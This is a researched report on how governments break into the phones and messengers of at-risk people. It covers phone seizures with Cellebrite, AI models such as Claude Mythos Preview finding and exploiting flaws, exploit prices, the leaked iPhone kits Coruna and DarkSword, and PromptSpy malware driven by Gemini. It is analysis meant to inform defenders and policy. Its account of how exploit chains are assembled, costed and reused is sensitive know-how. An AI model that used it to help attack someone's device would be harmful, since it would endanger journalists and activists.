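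Amnesty also found that authorities sometimes need a zero-day even after seizing a phone. Its researchers worked with Google to study logs from the phone of a protest organiser whom the Serbian authorities had detained. They learned that Cellebrite's tool relied on an Android flaw that had no fix at the time. The discovery led to a patch for millions of devices.

Cellebrite later cut off its Serbian customer, but authorities elsewhere continued to extract data from phones in custody and infect them, and Serbian activists were still targeted with NoviSpy. CyberScoop reported that, according to SHARE Foundation, signs in the two NoviSpy cases of 2026 pointed to the police or the secret service.

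Citizen Lab's *From Protest to Peril*, published in January 2026, describes seven cases from Jordan, most of them connected with protests over Gaza. The researchers had examined four phones and obtained court records for the other three cases, and they knew of dozens more. One student organiser refused to give interrogators a passcode, so officers unlocked the phone by holding it up to the student's face. When the student collected the phone after being released from prison, the passcode was written on tape on the back. The researchers could not work out how the police had obtained it. Cellebrite's tool had apparently tried passcodes on another activist's older iPhone by using a well-known flaw that Apple cannot fix with a software update.

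The next case came from Kenya, where police arrested Boniface Mwangi, an activist who plans to run for president in 2027, in July 2025. They kept his Samsung phone until September and returned it with its password removed. Citizen Lab's *Not Safe for Politics* (2026) reports traces of Cellebrite's software on the phone from the days just after the arrest, when the police had it. The researchers accept that such tools have legitimate uses, but list reported abuses in ten countries and territories. Only the reports from Serbia, Jordan and Kenya have forensic confirmation. Cellebrite says it licenses its products only for lawful use, with a warrant or the owner's consent. It dismissed the Jordanian and Kenyan findings and would not commit to investigating them, according to *Cellebrite cut off Serbia citing abuse of its phone unlocking tools*.

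Whether police need a flaw depends partly on whether the phone has been unlocked since it last restarted. If it hasn't, much of its data stays encrypted, and extraction tools usually recover less. Once the owner has unlocked it, a tool may be able to get in through a flaw in the code that handles accessories plugged into the charging port. That code probably contains exploitable mistakes because phones support many obscure accessories. Citizen Lab points out that defensive researchers often give such flaws low priority because nobody can trigger them remotely.

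### The encryption itself

None of these attackers had to break the encryption, but AI may eventually threaten that too. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview had developed the attack, which effectively halves HAWK's key strength, in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. It did not endanger anyone's messages, because HAWK was only a candidate for a future standard that nobody had deployed, and signatures prove who sent a message rather than hide its contents. The model also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a cipher in use almost everywhere, but the full cipher remains out of reach. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) expected ciphers like AES to hold up, because their designers deliberately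 make them messy and hard to untangle. He was less sure about public-key cryptography, which lets two phones agree on a secret key over an open network, because it rests on a handful of mathematical problems that too few people have studied. By October, according to Schneier's *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* (2026), Green was writing "rather pessimistic" posts about AI outperforming humans at attacking both kinds. Schneier was more optimistic because cryptographers tend to over-engineer their designs, though he had yet to set out the argument in detail. The HAWK attack supports Green's worry about newer public-key schemes more than any worry about AES. For now, AI is more likely to undermine a messenger's encryption through programming mistakes. Anthropic's model had already found some in several major cryptographic libraries, and these can be patched like other software flaws.

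### What cheaper zero-days could change

Most of the known attempts to break into people's messengers did not take a zero-day. In one campaign, attackers sent deceptive messages to nearly 14,000 Signal accounts, about eight times as many people as WhatsApp counted in its three disclosures of attacks that exploited flaws. The real gap is probably smaller, because everyone who receives a deceptive message can see and report it, while a zero-click attack may leave nothing for the victim to notice. Still, Russian intelligence succeeded in taking over thousands of accounts, so deception would remain a major route even if WhatsApp had missed most of the attacks that exploited flaws.

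Russia is also among the states that Scott-Railton says can develop their own exploits. It probably still uses deception on this scale because a fake invitation costs almost nothing to send, and the sender loses no exploit if the target reports it. Zero-days would have to become very cheap before they replaced deception.

Cheaper exploits could still give a government more access to the same people. A stolen Signal account exposes conversations in one app, often only from the day of the theft onward, while spyware exposes the whole phone. A government that now settles for stealing the account might infect the phone instead if an exploit chain cost a tenth as much.

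Governments that can hack phones remotely still seize them. Citizen Lab and its partners have identified 39 people in Jordan who were targeted with Pegasus between 2019 and 2023, and forensic traces suggest that the Jordanian authorities were using Cellebrite by 2020. Seizure would keep some advantages even if exploits became cheaper. Jordanian prosecutors used material from seized phones in court, which would be awkward with material obtained by secret hacking, and arrests also intimidate people.

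But an arrest alerts the target, and police can only arrest people they can reach. Amnesty International predicted in 2024 that authorities would turn to physical access as better security made remote attacks too expensive. Conversely, if AI makes remote attacks cheap again, a government could watch an organiser for months without arresting them, and the organiser would have no reason to stop using the phone.

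If flaws become easier to find, seizing phones could also become more effective. Police already hold many phones that they cannot fully unlock, particularly new models that have restarted. A flaw in the accessory code would help them even if it were useless for remote attacks. Phone makers could also use AI to search that neglected code, and early searches might find many flaws because the code has no long record of earlier repairs. Finding or fixing such flaws would not have changed the outcome for the Jordanian student, whose phone officers unlocked by holding it up to the student's face.

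People whom the other two routes don't reach have the most to lose from cheaper zero-days. An exiled journalist who ignores unexpected invitations and never returns home is fairly safe from phishing and from the police there. To read the journalist's messages, the government must use a working exploit or hack someone the journalist is messaging. Such people are probably a minority of at-risk users, but they often hold other people's secrets. One successful attack on an exiled editor could expose sources still in the country, where the police can arrest them.

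## What can AI now do in finding and exploiting flaws?

AI models can now find serious flaws in heavily tested software with little human help, and the best can turn some of those flaws into working exploits. Most of the published evidence concerns browsers, computers and servers. Much less is public about phones and messaging apps, which a government would have to hack to spy on someone like the exiled editor.

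### How a model searches for flaws

Programmers have automated part of this search for decades. The best-known method is fuzzing, in which one program feeds another millions of randomly altered inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzzing takes few resources, and a crash is solid evidence that something is wrong. But it finds only the mistakes its inputs trigger, and it tends to miss those that never cause a crash, such as a login flaw that lets in unauthorized users.

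*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic in which the model read a program's source code and hypothesized where a flaw might be. It then ran the program to test the hypothesis, repeating this as often as necessary, and finished with either a report that demonstrated the flaw or a statement that it had found none. Another copy of the model checked whether each reported flaw was real and important enough to pass on.

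Running a program matters as much as reading its code when looking for flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had earlier tried models such as GPT-4 that only read the code, but too many of their reports were wrong for the method to be practical. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) states that only months earlier, open-source projects had mostly known AI-written bug reports as "unwanted slop", quick to generate and slow to refute. Newer models could build and run their own test cases, and so discard guesses that failed.

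One of the flaws Anthropic's model found was in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. Researchers had fuzzed FFmpeg so thoroughly that there are whole papers on how to do it, but this flaw had survived since 2010 because only a specially built frame, unlike any in real video, would trigger it. It was fairly minor, and Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker would struggle to turn it into an exploit.

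News reports often count flaws of very different severity together. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) separates a candidate report, which is only a suspicion, from an accepted vulnerability, which the software's maintainers have confirmed. Neither is the same as an exploit chain that works against a real target. A government that wants to read someone's messages needs such a chain, but most of the large numbers published in 2026 don't count exploit chains.

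### Firefox: 22 flaws, then 271

The Firefox results are among the most reliable because Mozilla, not the AI company, decided which reports described real vulnerabilities. Over two weeks in early 2026, Anthropic's researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to scan nearly 6,000 of the browser's source files. They sent Mozilla 112 reports, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). All 112 described real bugs, but only 22 of the bugs were vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025.

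Mozilla then built its own system for running such searches, and later added the more capable Claude Mythos Preview to it. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that this model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 flaws from all sources that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders had reported 41 of them. Based on Mozilla's rough breakdown of the rest, its AI system found about four in five of the 423.

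The increase from 22 to 271 probably overstates how much the model itself improved. Mozilla's engineers knew the code, could build on existing testing equipment, and could direct the model to the parts most likely to contain flaws. Some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old, so April's figure also includes part of a backlog that can only be cleared once. Mozilla does not think it has found everything in that backlog.

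Mozilla rates a flaw as high severity based on symptoms, such as particular kinds of memory error, and usually doesn't check whether an attacker could exploit it. Its 180 high-severity flaws were not 180 ways to break into someone's computer. As on a phone, an attacker usually needs more than one flaw to break in. Several of the examples Mozilla published were ways out of a compartment, or sandbox, and would help only an attacker already inside it.

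The searches also showed that some older protections work. Outside researchers had reported several sandbox escapes that relied on the same weakness, and Mozilla had redesigned that part of the browser instead of fixing each case separately. Its engineers found many attempts at the same kind of escape in the model's logs, and the new design had blocked them all.

### From a flaw to an exploit

Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Ben Asher and colleagues asked it to write exploits for the Firefox flaws it had found. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and only in a test environment where the researchers had removed the sandbox and some other protections. They wrote in early March that the gap between finding and exploiting flaws was unlikely to last very long.

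It lasted about a month, until Carlini and colleagues reported on 7 April that they had repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced a working exploit 181 times. This counts successful attempts, not different flaws. The exploits worked only against Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages, so each would be at most the first step of an attack on a real user.

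The model could also put several steps together. In one case it wrote a browser exploit that used four flaws in sequence and escaped the sandboxes of both the browser and the operating system. In another, the researchers worked with the model to build a web page that could alter the core of a visitor's operating system. The victim only had to open the page, as with the single-use links that Intellexa's customers send to their targets' phones. Anthropic didn't name the browsers because their makers had not yet fixed the flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), written by members of the same team, reports that this ability to assemble a complete attack had concerned them most in internal testing.

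Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers, and wrote an exploit that let anyone on the internet take full control of a machine running FreeBSD's file-sharing service. It did both without human help after the initial request. It also found flaws in the core of Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it did not produce a working remote exploit in several thousand scans, because Linux has several layers of defence.

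It did better when it could already run code on the Linux machine. In nearly a dozen cases it combined two to four flaws to gain full control. Android is built on the core of Linux, and an exploit chain for a phone often needs a similar step. But Android restricts apps more tightly than an ordinary Linux computer does, so the same exploits might not work there.

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to weaken protections that mainly make an attack tedious more than those that create a hard barrier. Tedious steps deter a human specialist with limited time, but a model can work through them quickly. The researchers expect hard barriers to remain important, such as randomising where the system's core sits in memory, which often forces an attacker to find a second flaw that reveals its location.

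Models also reduce the skill an attacker needs. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a flaw that would let them run code on another machine, and had a working exploit by the next morning. However, they worked at the company that built the model and had colleagues who could set up the test.

Outsiders could check little of this at first, because software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws when Anthropic announced them. Anthropic had paid security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and in 89% of cases they gave exactly the same severity rating as the model. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 23,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects, according to *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (Cimpanu, 2026). They were still analysing these findings, so maintainers may eventually accept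 fewer.

### Phones and messengers

Unlike Firefox and Linux, much of the software on a phone does not have public source code, but this is less of an obstacle to finding flaws than it used to be. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview finished programs without their source code, and it reconstructed a plausible version of the code to search. It found flaws in firmware, the low-level software that runs a device's hardware, that let the researchers take full control of smartphones. They did not name the phones or say whether an attacker would need physical access to one. If physical access is needed, the flaws would be more useful to police with a seized phone than to a spyware vendor.

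Apple's security notices show that AI is also finding flaws in iPhone software. In November 2025, Apple credited Google's AI agent Big Sleep with finding five flaws in WebKit, the engine that displays web pages in Safari and other iPhone apps (The Hacker News, 2025). Researchers using Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's Codex Security found four of the WebKit flaws that Apple fixed in June 2026 (Paganini, 2026, *Apple Fixes WebKit Flaws in iOS and macOS*). A month later, Apple credited AI tools in several places in one day's security updates (Mendes, 2026, *Claude, Codex, and other AI tools credited in today’s Apple security releases*).

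The credits do not show how much of the work the AI did. Notebookcheck's *Apple iOS 26.6* reports that Apple credited one WebKit flaw to two Anthropic researchers "with Claude", but that neither company explained how the researchers and Claude had divided the work. Malicious web content could use the flaw to crash Safari. It was one of 87 flaws that Apple fixed in iOS 26.6, none of which Apple marked as already exploited. *iOS, macOS 27.2 Patch 286 Bugs* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Apple's iOS and macOS 27.2 updates fixed 286 flaws in October. That total includes Mac flaws, so it cannot be compared directly with the 87, and it covers flaws found by any method.

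Two public results concern Signal, and neither would have let a government break into a phone remotely. In March 2026 an AI agent built by GitHub Security Lab found a flaw in the Android version of Signal distributed on Signal's own website. A malicious app already on the phone could have used it to copy photos, documents and voice notes from the user's conversations. A human researcher verified the flaw, and Signal fixed it within three days. The version in Google's app store did not have the flaw, so the people exposed were those who avoid that store, sometimes for privacy.

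The other flaw was less serious and did not expose any messages. *How One Image Can Break Signal* (Fort, 2025) describes how an AI tool made by Fort's security company, Aisle, found that a malicious picture in an Android phone's gallery could stop Signal from sending attachments. The mistake had been in the app for almost five years, and Signal fixed it within 22 hours of Aisle's report.

Nobody appears to have published an AI-built zero-click attack on Signal, WhatsApp or iMessage. A researcher who had built one would have good reason to keep it quiet until most phones had the fix. But the known results include most of the parts such an attack needs. Models have found flaws in the code that phones use to display outside content, escaped sandboxes on computers and taken control of smartphones through their firmware. No model is publicly known to have combined these steps on a current phone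 without the victim doing anything.

### What attackers have done with AI

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), several criminal groups had planned to use the exploit in a mass attack. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. An attacker who already had a valid username and password could use it to skip the second step of a two-step login.

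Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The developer of the targeted tool had written an exception into the login code that undermined the check. Fuzzing would have been unlikely to find this mistake because it never made the program crash, but a model can compare what the code is meant to do with what it does. Google warned the developer, who has since fixed the flaw. The article reports that the criminals may have failed anyway, because mistakes in how they implemented the exploit probably got in the way.

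Google inferred with high confidence from the style of the code that the criminals had used AI, though it did not think they had used its own model, Gemini. The exploit was a readable script full of textbook explanations, and it included a severity score that the model had apparently invented. But this kind of evidence is easy to remove. If the criminals had deleted the comments and tidied up the script, Google might have recorded the exploit as an ordinary zero-day.

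Groups linked to governments were using AI too. Google found that UNC2814, a suspected Chinese group, used Gemini to look for flaws in TP-Link router software. The North Korean group APT45 sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them, which Google thought would have been impractical without AI. Another suspected Chinese group used AI agents to probe a Japanese technology company and a cybersecurity platform in East Asia. Google did not connect any of this work to a new zero-day. The targets were network equipment and companies, which state espionage groups already favoured before AI.

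### Are AI-found flaws more dangerous?

Two studies from 2026 compare flaws that researchers found with AI to other flaws. They seem to disagree, mainly because they measure different things.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that half of the flaws Google identified as probably AI-found allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of other flaws. Remote code execution lets an attacker run instructions on a device from elsewhere. Google also rated 58% of the probably AI-found flaws as medium risk, compared with 28% of the others.

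Google rated 39% of AI-found flaws as low risk, compared with 69% of the others. Nearly all the rest in both groups were medium risk. About 3% of each group was rated higher, so AI-found flaws were no more likely to be among the most dangerous. Google thinks the difference in ratings largely reflects researchers' tendency to point their AI tools at important systems and sensitive code.

CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that the firm VulnCheck identified 1,061 AI-found flaws from the first half of 2026, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. The exploitation rate for all flaws disclosed in that period was about the same.

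| | Google | VulnCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited in 2026 | 141 in eight months | 495 in six months |
| Share of all disclosed flaws exploited | 0.23% | About 1.3% |
| Result for AI-found flaws | Half allow remote code execution, against 26% of others | 1.3% exploited, in line with all flaws |

The two exploitation rates differ more than fivefold, mostly because VulnCheck counts many more flaws as exploited. Nearly a third of the exploited flaws it counted were in content management systems, the software behind many websites. Its comparison between AI-found and other flaws is still valid because it applies the same standard to both. But it includes only 14 exploited AI-found flaws, so the true rate for AI-found flaws could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%, or about half to 1.7 times the general rate.

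The period also came too early to capture the full effect of AI. Anthropic started giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April, and Microsoft and OpenAI unveiled their main programmes for finding flaws only in May. Microsoft's monthly update fixed a record 206 flaws in June, then 622 in July. If attackers start exploiting flaws fixed in the later updates, those attacks will appear only in later studies.

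Attackers exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, according to Google's data, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The number of new flaws disclosed each month doubled between January and August. Google's researchers attributed most of the growth in exploitation to n-days, which AI may help attackers exploit by analysing published fixes. They wrote, in a passage quoted by The Record, that the cause was not "a flood of new zero-days". But exploited zero-days also increased, from an average of eight a month to 11. On those rounded figures, zero-days make up about three of the seven additional flaws exploited each month.

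Attackers can exploit flaws that researchers found with AI. In early 2026 an AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust, software that companies use for remote access to their computers. One group was exploiting it within four days of its publication, and five more had joined within a week. VulnCheck's 14 cases may include similar ones, so they do not show that attackers used AI.

Neither study can show much about attacks on at-risk users. Like Google's annual count of zero-days, both miss flaws that attackers still keep secret, and they can identify AI's role only where someone has disclosed it. If a spyware vendor used AI to find an iPhone flaw and the flaw later became public, it would be one entry among tens of thousands, even though it might have been enough to read the messages of dozens of journalists.

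### Are spyware vendors using it?

No public case appears to tie an AI-found exploit to a spyware vendor. The attackers whom Google Threat Intelligence Group described in a May report as using AI to find or exploit flaws were criminals and groups linked to China and North Korea. The same report describes PromptSpy, Android malware that sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap. It can also record the owner's PIN or unlock pattern and use it later to get back in. PromptSpy uses AI to operate a phone that is already infected, not to find flaws, and Google did not link it to a vendor.

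This lack of known cases is only weak evidence that vendors are not using AI, because investigators would struggle to recognise one. They often fail to recover the exploit, as in the attacks on Al Jazeera. When they do, they are likely to get machine code without the chatty comments that revealed the criminals' use of AI. Google's John Hultquist said that for each zero-day his team could trace to AI there were "probably many more", according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns*.

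The fix for a flaw doesn't reveal how the attacker found it either. In September 2026 Apple fixed a flaw in CoreGraphics, the code that draws images and documents on its devices. MacRumors' *iOS 26.7.1 Fixes Vulnerability Used in Targeted Attacks* (2026) reports that a malicious file could trigger the flaw, and that Apple believed someone had used it against a small number of people. Such narrow targeting is typical of spyware, but the flaw and its fix would look the same whether a specialist had found the flaw by hand, by fuzzing or with a model.

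AI companies can sometimes see what their customers are doing, which is how Google knew about the routers. They would see nothing if a vendor ran an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own computers. Attacks also become public only after a delay, so exploits that vendors developed after the models improved in the spring may still be in secret use.

Vendors have a reason to try these models because they lose income whenever a phone maker breaks one of their exploits. They also employ specialists who could check a model's findings and finish its incomplete work. It would be surprising if none had tried. It is much less certain whether the models have given them exploits they could not have built before, and the answer may have to come from a former employee or from leaked documents like Intellexa's.

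## Does cheaper discovery give more governments the means to attack?

A government that cannot build its own phone exploits has to buy them, and the best ones have become more expensive over the past decade. If AI makes flaws cheap to find, poorer governments, smaller vendors and local police forces may be able to afford attacks that were once too expensive for them. But finding flaws is only one of the costs of attacking a phone, and the highest published prices for exploits had not fallen by spring 2026.

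### What scarcity cost

Exploit brokers advertise what they will pay researchers. In 2019 Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offered up to $3 million for a full phone exploit chain. By 2024 its top offer was $9 million, for a zero-click chain delivered by text message, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. Pesoli and colleagues list its offers for other targets that year:

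| Target | Crowdfense's offer in 2024 |
|---|---|
| iPhone | $5 million to $7 million |
| Android phone | Up to $5 million |
| WhatsApp or iMessage | $3 million to $5 million |
| Safari browser | Up to $3.5 million |
| Chrome browser | Up to $3 million |

People in the trade attributed the rise in prices to better security, which made each exploit take longer to build. Flaws in routers, firewalls and similar equipment cost much less, according to TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*, which compared brokers' lists in early 2026. ForkLog's *The zero-day market* reports that Crowdfense was still offering up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit and $5 million for an Android one that spring.

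The few known sales were for much less than these advertised prices. The best evidence comes from the criminal case against Peter Williams, an executive at Trenchant, which makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight exploit components from the company and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* gives prices from the court records. Williams signed contracts to sell the first component for about $240,000, another for $2 million and one in June 2025 for $500,000. In one case he also agreed to provide support for $10,000 a month.

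*What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) puts the price at about $162,000 per exploit, which is the $1.3 million Williams is known to have received divided by eight. The contracts promised more than $4 million, so full payment would have averaged about $500,000 per exploit. Both figures are far below Operation Zero's advertised top price of $20 million, partly because Williams sold components that the buyer still had to fit into a chain, and partly because buyers in this trade pay in instalments and can stop if a fix makes the exploit useless. Williams admitted that the thefts had cost Trenchant $35 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

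Governments that buy from a spyware vendor pay for a complete service. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) lists $61 million in payments to NSO Group that Mexican authorities disclosed. It also lists a $55 million sale by NSO to Saudi Arabia, though that figure comes from one news outlet's anonymous sources. Other vendors have charged less. The paper includes a leaked invoice for €960,000 from Hacking Team, an Italian vendor, to Sudan, so a government with about a million euros could buy some kind of spyware.

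These totals do not show how many phones each customer could hack. Prices for a single target are rarer and vary widely. The same list gives $900,000 as the cost of unlocking one iPhone, which had belonged to an attacker in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting. Ellis cites a 2025 US indictment alleging that i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into. The police and intelligence agencies that hired i-Soon were paying for someone's correspondence, and it made little difference to them whether i-Soon used a zero-day or a stolen password.

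### From a cheap flaw to a phone attack

In May 2026, Pesoli and colleagues set out what it costs defenders to turn an AI model's output into something useful. Defenders find possible flaws, check them, work out how much harm each could do, prepare a fix and get it accepted. An attacker starts in the same way but then has to turn the usable flaws into a reliable exploit chain, deliver it to the target's phone and keep the attack hidden.

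Finding possible flaws has become remarkably cheap. In one search, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview 1,000 times for under $20,000, or less than $20 a run, and got several dozen findings. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean between 24 and 48:

- $20,000 ÷ 48 findings ≈ $417 per finding
- $20,000 ÷ 24 findings ≈ $833 per finding

Both figures are upper limits, since the search cost less than $20,000. Security Boulevard's *Saturday Security* (2026) gives a much lower figure, about $50, for a 27-year-old flaw the search found in the operating system OpenBSD, but this counts only the run that found it. Nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of finding the flaw should include a share of the cost of the other runs.

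A finding may turn out to be a harmless bug, or no bug at all. When Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox, it produced about five reports for each of the 22 vulnerabilities that Mozilla accepted. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking 112 such reports would cost between $5,600 and $56,000, if each took an expert between half an hour and two hours at $100 to $250 an hour. They also assume, for illustration, that the search itself cost between $5,000 and $20,000. The combined cost is about $480 to $3,450 per vulnerability.

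An attacker can use only some of those vulnerabilities. The cost of each usable one is:

(finding + checking + testing whether an attack is possible) ÷ (reports × share that are real vulnerabilities × share of those that an attacker could exploit)

If an attacker could exploit one in ten, finding and checking alone would cost between $4,800 and $34,500 per usable flaw. That is still cheap for this market, but many times the $417 a reader might infer from the first calculation.

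Writing the exploits adds another cost. Opus 4.6's two crude Firefox exploits, which worked only with some protections switched off, cost about $4,000, including failed attempts. A human team can spend months on a flaw and then discover that it gives too little control, doesn't combine with the other flaws or fails against a protection on the target's phone.

The $2,000 figure was already out of date when Pesoli and colleagues published it. If Mythos Preview's 181 successes in the same experiment also cost $4,000 in total, each partial exploit cost about $22. If the total was ten times higher, each still cost only about $220. Since the start of 2026, the cost of writing exploits has probably fallen faster than the cost of any other stage, at least for software on computers.

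Finding three flaws at $833 each would cost about $2,500, yet Crowdfense offers up to $7 million for an iPhone chain that might use three. Part of the difference covers the later stages and failed attempts, and part is a premium the buyer pays to be the only one who knows about the flaws. So when finding flaws gets cheaper, the price of a chain doesn't fall by the same proportion.

The cost of delivering an exploit has little to do with finding flaws. Intellexa's customers sent single-use links, and Discover-Tech ran what looked like an ordinary advertising business for years to reach people's devices. AI can write a convincing message to go with a link, but it cannot easily create an advertising company with an established reputation. A zero-click exploit against a messaging app spares the attacker some of this work, which may be why it costs more than one that needs a click.

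Keeping an exploit working can cost more than building it. Drawing on talks by Mark Dowd, a veteran exploit developer, Ellis argues that on the best-protected phones, maintenance overtakes all the earlier costs within 12 to 18 months. Every update may break part of the exploit chain. Ellis imagines a $7 million chain that needs $200,000 of maintenance a month, or $2.4 million a year. Williams's support contract was for $10,000 a month, but it covered only one component and committed him to just three months.

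AI could reduce these maintenance costs considerably. Models are good at tasks where the goal is known and the result can be tested quickly, such as adapting an old exploit to a new software version. They can also build exploits for published flaws. Ellis cites a system, CVE-Genie, that did this for 51% of the flaws it tried, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. A government content to attack people whose phones are out of date may gain more from these exploits than from cheap zero-days.

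Staying hidden remains expensive because every use of an exploit gives someone a chance to capture it. In Operation Triangulation, a campaign that Kaspersky discovered in 2023, the attackers had to reinfect phones every two or three days because the spyware did not survive a restart. Dowd noted that each reinfection gave investigators another opportunity to record the whole exploit chain. A government with cheap replacements could accept that risk more often than one with a single chain, which would have to choose its targets carefully.

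### The argument that spyware will spread

In May 2026 the Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* argued that AI will spread spyware capabilities to more vendors and governments. It says a shortage of skill has limited the spyware market, especially for iPhones, because only a handful of vendors can keep finding the flaws they need. AI eases that shortage, so mid-level vendors can expand and new ones can start with less capital. Governments may also build their own tools. Vendors with lower costs need less income to survive, so sanctions that reduce their sales hurt them less. The article also expects AI to automate the expertise needed to operate the tools, so that people outside the spyware industry can use them.

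The article wrongly describes the zero-day that criminals had developed with AI as a way around two-factor login across Google's products. Google had reported a flaw in another developer's administration tool. The argument doesn't depend on this mistake; it depends more on Coruna and DarkSword, two iPhone exploit kits that the article cites as evidence that powerful tools have already reached people who could not have built them.

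### Coruna

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit with 23 exploits that form five complete chains. The kit could attack iPhones running any major version from iOS 13 (September 2019) to iOS 17.2.1 (December 2023). Each exploit works only on certain versions, so covering many phones takes many exploits and a lot of work.

Google first saw parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance vendor used it against selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group that Google calls UNC6353 used it on hacked Ukrainian websites to attack selected iPhone users from one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake financial websites. They used it to try to steal cryptocurrency from anyone who visited on a vulnerable iPhone, regardless of location.

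Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the phone security company iVerify, estimated that Coruna had taken millions of dollars to build and thought it was very likely a US government tool, according to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). Two former employees of Trenchant's parent company, L3Harris, told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of it. Nobody has established how the kit leaked, according to Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch*, so it remains unproven that Williams sold it to the Russians. Google does not know how it passed from one group to the next, though it suspects an active market in "second hand" exploits.

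In the Williams case, Operation Zero resold some of the stolen tools to at least one other buyer, according to US officials. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians, and he kept selling. An exploit is easy to copy, so the cost of developing it does not limit how many others can later use it.

Coruna was already old when Google saw it in use. The exploit that Google recovered in February 2025 relied on a flaw that Apple had fixed more than a year earlier. Later users were therefore attacking people who had not updated their iPhones, and the kit did not work on the latest software. It also stopped running if it detected Lockdown Mode, a setting that blocks many of the features attackers rely on.

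### DarkSword

DarkSword, the other kit, spread while some of the flaws it exploited still had no fix. It used six flaws to take over iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that attackers exploited three of them as zero-days. Google told Apple about the flaws in late 2025, and Apple fixed the last of them in iOS 26.3.

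Four sets of attackers used the DarkSword kit within about five months. In November 2025 an unidentified group used a website imitating Snapchat to attack people in Saudi Arabia. The same month Google saw DarkSword in Turkey, in activity linked to PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance vendor. In January Google found another PARS Defense customer using the kit in Malaysia. UNC6353, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna, attacked visitors to Ukrainian websites with DarkSword from at least December until March 2026. Google thinks other vendors or attackers probably had the kit too. In March someone leaked it on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, according to ForkLog.

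These attackers differed in skill. The group in Saudi Arabia ran a version that sent some phones an exploit written for different software. UNC6353 left a comment in Russian suggesting it did not know whether one piece of the code was necessary. PARS Defense was more careful and encrypted the exploits in transit to the target's phone. All three had adapted the same basic code, but each used different spyware after the break-in.

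DarkSword is good evidence that people can use exploits they could not have written, but poor evidence that AI made this possible. Google reported no sign that AI had helped to build the exploits in either kit, and Coruna's developers must have done most of their work before models could do it. The only hint of AI was in the program that the Chinese criminals added to Coruna to steal cryptocurrency. Some of its messages contained emojis and read as though a language model might have written them.

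AI could still make leaked kits more dangerous. Google warns that attackers who obtained Coruna now have advanced techniques they can combine with newly discovered flaws. A kit already contains methods for getting past an iPhone's protections and code that connects the steps of an attack. When Apple fixes a flaw the kit relies on, the kit's owner needs a replacement, and a model might be able to find one. In November the group in Saudi Arabia received an exploit for iOS 18.7 that was largely its iOS 18.6 exploit with different memory addresses. No public case shows attackers using AI to repair a leaked phone kit, but doing so would take much less work than building an exploit chain from scratch.

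### Would weaker vendors grow?

PARS Defense is the kind of company the Atlantic Council has in mind. It had customers in at least two countries, its own spyware and the ability to hide its attacks, but it used exploits that other attackers also had. A cheap supply of flaws would greatly benefit such a vendor, because it could stop relying on a shared exploit kit that might fail for all its users as soon as one careless group exposed it.

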